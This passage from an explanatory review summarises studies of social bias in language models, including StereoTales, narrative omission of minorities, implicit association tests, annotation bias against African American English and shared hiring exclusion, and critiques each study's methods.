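Two further checks limit how much the comparative gaps matter in practice. When the context did contain the answer, the difference between the settings nearly disappeared. When Marcuzzi and colleagues let models decline to answer, the ten main models declined in 80% to nearly 100% of BBQ comparisons about gender. The researchers point out that the few answers a model does give can still show a preference, and they call the effect of this option on preferences marginal. On BBQ, though, that preference shrank by more than 5 points in nine of the ten models.

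### What changes along with size

Size is also ambiguous in newer models, many of which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. When Marcuzzi and colleagues included all 19 models, the contrast between the two settings depended on whether they measured size by total parameters or by parameters used per token.

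| Models and measure of size | Significant correlations, comparative | Significant correlations, isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models that use all their parameters | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| All 19, total parameters | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| All 19, parameters in use | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Size is also hard to separate from family among the 12 models. The two largest have 70 billion parameters each and are both based on Meta's Llama, while the next largest have about 32 billion. The two 70-billion-parameter models had the largest DiscrimEvalGen gender gaps of the ten main models, at 0.50 and 0.77. The correlation of 0.82 may therefore reflect how Meta trained Llama as much as it reflects size. Comparing sizes within a family avoids this problem, and Marcuzzi and colleagues report that the larger model usually had the larger gap in those comparisons too.

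Newer and larger models generally train on more text, from different sources and with different filters. These differences could easily outweigh the effect of size. In the CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues compared, the training dataset predicted bias, while the number of parameters did not. Even though all the Pythia models in the pronoun-swapping experiment were trained on the same text, the larger ones were less biased on one test and more biased on another.

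Models of different sizes can also differ in post-training. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. The score for overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, while the score for covert stereotypes did not change significantly (0.153 to 0.187). Someone comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3.5 could easily attribute the fall in overt stereotyping to size, when at least part of it came from human feedback.

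## Audits of deployed models

Because the training data of most widely used chatbots are secret, outside auditors can only compare what a chatbot writes about different groups, or check its output against a reference such as a census. If a chatbot mentions smuggling in 80% of its answers about our imaginary people and in 2% of its answers about everyone else, an auditor can report a large and probably harmful difference. But the auditor can't tell whether the chatbot amplified the association in its training data, reproduced it or weakened it.

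### StereoTales

Older tests no longer find much bias in the best models. A recent version of Claude Opus scored 99.7% on BBQ. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for bias in stories. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as being non-binary or having a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The 79 attributes and 36 situations made 2,844 prompts, and translations by native speakers brought the number of languages to ten. Each of 23 models wrote one story per prompt in each language, more than 650,000 in total. Three language models then read every story and recorded the character's other attributes, such as religion and occupation.

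The team tested each model's stories in two steps. They first checked whether a whole category, such as occupation, depended on the attribute in the prompt. If it did, they looked for the particular pairs responsible. They kept a pair only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and if its lift was at least 2:

lift = P(trait | group) / P(trait)

For example, if 10% of all characters work in the arts but 29% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 2.9.

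This produced 784 associations when the team combined all the languages and 1,469 when they tested each language separately, or 1,580 different associations in total. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether the associations reinforce harmful stereotypes, with about eight people rating each one. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. By this standard, 118 of the 784 were harmful, and every model produced between 20 and 45 of them. Six appeared in all 23 models:

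| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute the models tended to add | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Basic education | Trades and manual labour | 2.7 |
| Trades and manual labour | Basic education | 4.7 |
| Low income | Basic education | 2.6 |
| Non-binary | Arts and creative industries | 2.9 |
| Poor health | Disability | 2.6 |
| Conservative | Retired | 2.7 |

Only the association about non-binary people concerns a small minority. Some of the others describe real patterns; for example, people with low incomes often have less education. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that repeating a true pattern can still reinforce a stigma. Lift compares characters only with other characters, so a lift of 2.6 doesn't show whether the models exaggerate the real pattern.

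Lift can also be misleading for small groups, because a high lift can still mean a small share of characters. When the prompt specified a job in business, finance or law, 12 models made the character Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8. Nine models also gave Jewish characters these jobs unusually often, but with a lift of only 2.4. If 0.5% of all characters were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would make only 4.4% of the characters with these jobs Jewish. The method also misses links with very common traits, because a trait that 60% of all characters have can never reach a lift of 2.

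A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues think this is because developers use similar pretraining data and similar post-training. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it without the data. The same three models also extracted the attributes from every story, so a stereotype in those three could affect the results for all 23 models. Manual checks in English and French found few invented attributes, so this is less of a concern for those two languages.

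### The same models in different languages

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. The harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch overlapped considerably, while those in Spanish and Portuguese overlapped less. A few associations, such as the one between administrative jobs and women, appeared in all ten languages.

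The team also listed the majority groups and the protected minorities for each language. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a group in languages where it is the majority, and more where it is a protected minority. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the languages where they are the majority. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the word "Christian" in an English prompt leads models to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant. Reporting bias could contribute, because writers seldom mention that somebody is Christian when most people around them are.

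The finding that half of the associations are so local is less certain than it looks, because each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute in each language. With so few stories, a model could have an equally strong association in all ten languages and pass the significance test in only a few. The regional overlaps are harder to explain by small samples. The count of harmful associations is probably too low, because British raters may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

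Le Jeune and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations. This is some evidence against the idea that models stereotype more where they have less data, although it concerns rare languages rather than rare groups.

### Missing characters and subordinate ones

StereoTales names a group in the prompt, so it can't show how often models leave that group out. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, using 500,000 stories from five models that were current in 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, without mentioning race, gender or sexual orientation. Half of the prompts included no difference in power between characters (for example, a doctor working overtime),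 and the other half added one (a doctor treating a patient).

The researchers estimated race from the characters' names and gender from words such as pronouns. For the prompts without a power difference, they compared each group's share of characters with its share of the US population:

representation ratio = share of characters / share of population

In stories about work, the median ratio across the five models was 1.34 for White people and 0.22 for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. Across all the stories, the ratio for non-binary people was 0.10.

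For Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the ratio in stories about work was 0.66, but this may overstate how often they appear. The method uses a character's name to count the character as a fraction of a person from each group. If one in 500 people called Sarah were a Pacific Islander, a thousand stories about Sarah would count as two Pacific Islander characters, even if no reader would recognise any of them as Pacific Islanders. Shieh and colleagues found hardly any names with more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or more than a 10% chance of belonging to an American Indian or Alaska Native.

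Minority characters became more common when the prompt added a subordinate character, mostly because they were the ones who needed help. The researchers measured this with a second ratio:

subordination ratio = share of subordinate characters / share of dominant characters

At work, the ratio was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for White men. At school, it was 0.45 for Asian women, who were more often the star student than the struggling one. A single score for how models portray Asian women would hide this contrast. Someone who counted only appearances would also think the prompts with a power difference had improved the representation of minorities.

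Omission can make stereotyping harder to detect. Most groups of non-binary characters seemed to appear more often in subordinate roles, but there were too few of these characters for the result to be statistically significant.

Shieh and colleagues write that the models "amplify" omission, but their baseline is the US Census. If Middle Eastern characters are as rare in the fiction the models learned from as they are in the models' output, the ratio of 0.22 could come entirely from the training data, without any amplification.

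### Portraying a group as all alike

A model can include a group and describe its members favourably, but still tell much the same story about each of them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), lists this "homogeneity bias" as one of three kinds of implicit bias in generated text. It reproduces two stories that show how the bias might arise. In one, an Asian woman emigrates from China, studies computer science and joins a technology company. In the other, a White man travels around the world. If most stories about Asian women mention immigration, while those about White men cover a wider range of subjects, the stories about Asian women will resemble one another more.

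Scarce data could make a model's stories about a small group uniform, if the model has learned only one or two specific things about that group. But a model can also write uniform stories about a group that appears often in its corpus. After post-training, for example, OLMo 3's stories about female workers were less varied than its stories about male workers. Scarcity can't explain this difference, because women are not rare in the corpus and the base model had shown the opposite pattern.

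A model might also write uniform stories about a group that appears often in its training data, if most of the text about that group covers the same few subjects. To separate this effect from scarcity, researchers could compare groups that are mentioned equally often but differ in the range of subjects covered. This requires an open corpus.

### Groups that most tests leave out

Most tests of bias cover large groups in the United States. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) covers 270 marginalised groups and 60 dominant ones in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and 22 Arab countries. It tests 23 models in English, German, Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. Many of the models were older or smaller than today's chatbots, though the set included GPT-4.

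Elsafoury and Hartmann tested models that fill in missing words. They inserted a group's name into pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not, and counted how often each model scored the toxic sentence higher. This generally happened more often for marginalised groups than for dominant ones. In Germany, it happened more often for Arab, Afghan and Syrian refugees than for Germans in most models, but sometimes less often for Ukrainian refugees than for Germans. The Arabic models often scored the toxic sentence higher for both marginalised and dominant religious and ethnic groups. The researchers suspect this comes from training on Western news translated into Arabic.

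Some of the least-covered groups had particularly low bias scores, including the Muhamash and the Ahmadi, two minorities in the Arab world. Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that these groups may be absent from the training data, so the models have no associations with them. They didn't count mentions in the data, but the explanation fits the finding that OLMo gave bland answers about Trinidad and more stereotyped ones about Mexico. A low bias score for a rare group may therefore mean only that the model has learned nothing about it. In that case, the score probably depends mostly on the other words in the test sentences.

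Measuring bias in languages other than English is also difficult. In a second test, models completed sentences about each group, and software checked the completions against a list of hurtful words. The open model Bloom produced such words in 27% of its English completions, 11.2% of its Standard Arabic ones and 1.4% of its German ones. But the list had 3,360 entries for English, 2,043 for German and 1,147 for Arabic, and some of the German and Arabic entries were English words. The differences between languages may therefore come more from the list than from the model.

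### What indirect tests reveal

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, showed how much measured bias depends on the form of the question. When they gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions from BBQ, 98% of the time it correctly answered that there was not enough information. When they asked it to write "black" or "white" after each word in a list, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

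This task is based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. The score for a model is

bias = (share of A's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of B's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

A and B are the two labels. GPT-4's answer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If half of the words after each label had been pleasant, the score would have been 0.

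Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on most of them. However, the strongest results may be partly about colours and not people. The average score was 0.705 for the words "black" and "white", but −0.027, not significantly different from zero, for names typical of Black and White Americans. English uses "black" for bad things that have nothing to do with race, as in "a black day", and a model could pair "black" with negative words for that reason.

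*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to follow human values increases their bias on word-association tasks, even though the models look unbiased on direct tests. The paper calls this amplification, but the comparison is with models that lack that training, not with the corpus.

### Whether associations predict decisions

Researchers have long disputed what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing view that people's scores reflect which concepts they have often encountered together, not hidden personal attitudes. That view suits language models, which learn from such co-occurrences. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which uses a similar test to study altruism, notes that models have no real reaction times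 and recommends treating the scores as explicit associations between words.

A model that pairs "black" with "awful" in a word-association task won't necessarily treat a Black applicant worse. Bai and colleagues tested whether the two are connected by having GPT-4 do the word task and then make a related decision, such as which of two people should lead a management workshop and which a wedding workshop. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%.

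This is weaker evidence than it seems. Both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4's word choices could have influenced its decision directly. The decisions also closely matched the word lists, as the researchers acknowledge, and GPT-4 had to give each person a different role. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 showed less bias, agreeing 91% of the time that a female student should study science and 100% that she should study humanities.

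*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with medical examples and ten models. In its detailed results, stronger associations predicted fewer discriminatory decisions, although its abstract reports the opposite. For gender, a one-point rise in the association score divided the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 18 (odds ratio 0.055). Jia and colleagues suggest that strong stereotypes trigger a model's safety training and subtler ones do not. They may instead have coded one of the variables in reverse, since both associations and decisions were stereotyped on average.

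The worst biases also differed between the two measures. Social class had one of the strongest associations (0.56) but the weakest bias in decisions (0.12), while religion had a weak association (0.18) and the strongest bias in decisions (0.40). Auditors can use word associations to choose where to look for discrimination, but they still need to test decisions directly.

### Judging what people write

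Researchers and companies now use language models to label large numbers of texts, for instance as toxic or professional. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on this task and collected more than four million judgements. In the first experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short biographies that differed only in the person's first name.

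The effects of names were mostly small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 showed a significant difference from White names. Models described people with Black names as self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with White names, and as aggressive 1.2 points more often. They described people with Asian names as intelligent 4.3 points more often, but as suited to leadership 3.2 points less often. These differences had the same direction in nearly all 19 models, but the results are not independent because every model was given the same biographies and names.

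In the second experiment, the models judged texts with the same content in Standard American English and in African American English. The differences were much larger:

| Judgement | Change when the text was in African American English |
|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 points |
| Written by an educated speaker | −69 points |
| Hireable | −31 points |
| Intelligent | −18 points |
| Angry | +15 points |
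| Toxic | +9 points |

The experiment had no equally informal texts in another dialect for comparison, so informality may explain some of the difference in professional tone. Informality is a less convincing reason to judge the writer less intelligent.

Names had the opposite effect to the dialect on hiring ratings. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points for Black names and 7.6 points for Arab names. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models favour Black applicants. Törnberg thinks developers may have overcorrected for the discrimination that is easiest to check and done little about prejudice against the dialect.

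### Rejection by every model at once

If many employers use similar models, the same applicant may get rejected everywhere. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, measured this with ten open models, comparing the base and post-trained versions of each. The models read a job advertisement and two applicants' profiles, then chose one applicant to interview. The researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest an applicant who was Black or White, male or female, and younger or older. They called an applicant "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

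The share of applicants excluded was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. It would have been about 1% if the models had decided independently and each was equally likely to prefer either applicant, and 50% if they had always agreed.

Most of this increase came not from prejudice but from post-trained models giving more weight to skills and work experience, which led them to choose the same applicant more often. Measures of how well applicants fitted the job explained 16.5% of the variation in post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% for base models. Demographic traits explained about 1.6%, almost the same as for base models.

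Age made the biggest difference between groups. Post-training reduced the interview rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. After post-training, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Models tended to favour Black and female applicants, as they did with names in Törnberg's study. Bai and colleagues found the reverse when GPT-4 had to assign a Black and a White candidate to the jobs of secretary and executive, though they used older models and a different kind of choice.

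Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training widens inequality in exclusion. Whether it does depends on the measure:

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Difference | 5.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Ratio | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The difference between the groups grew, but the ratio shrank because exclusion became much more common for everyone. The experiment had only one rival for each job, so the percentages don't measure how many people would be excluded from a real labour market.
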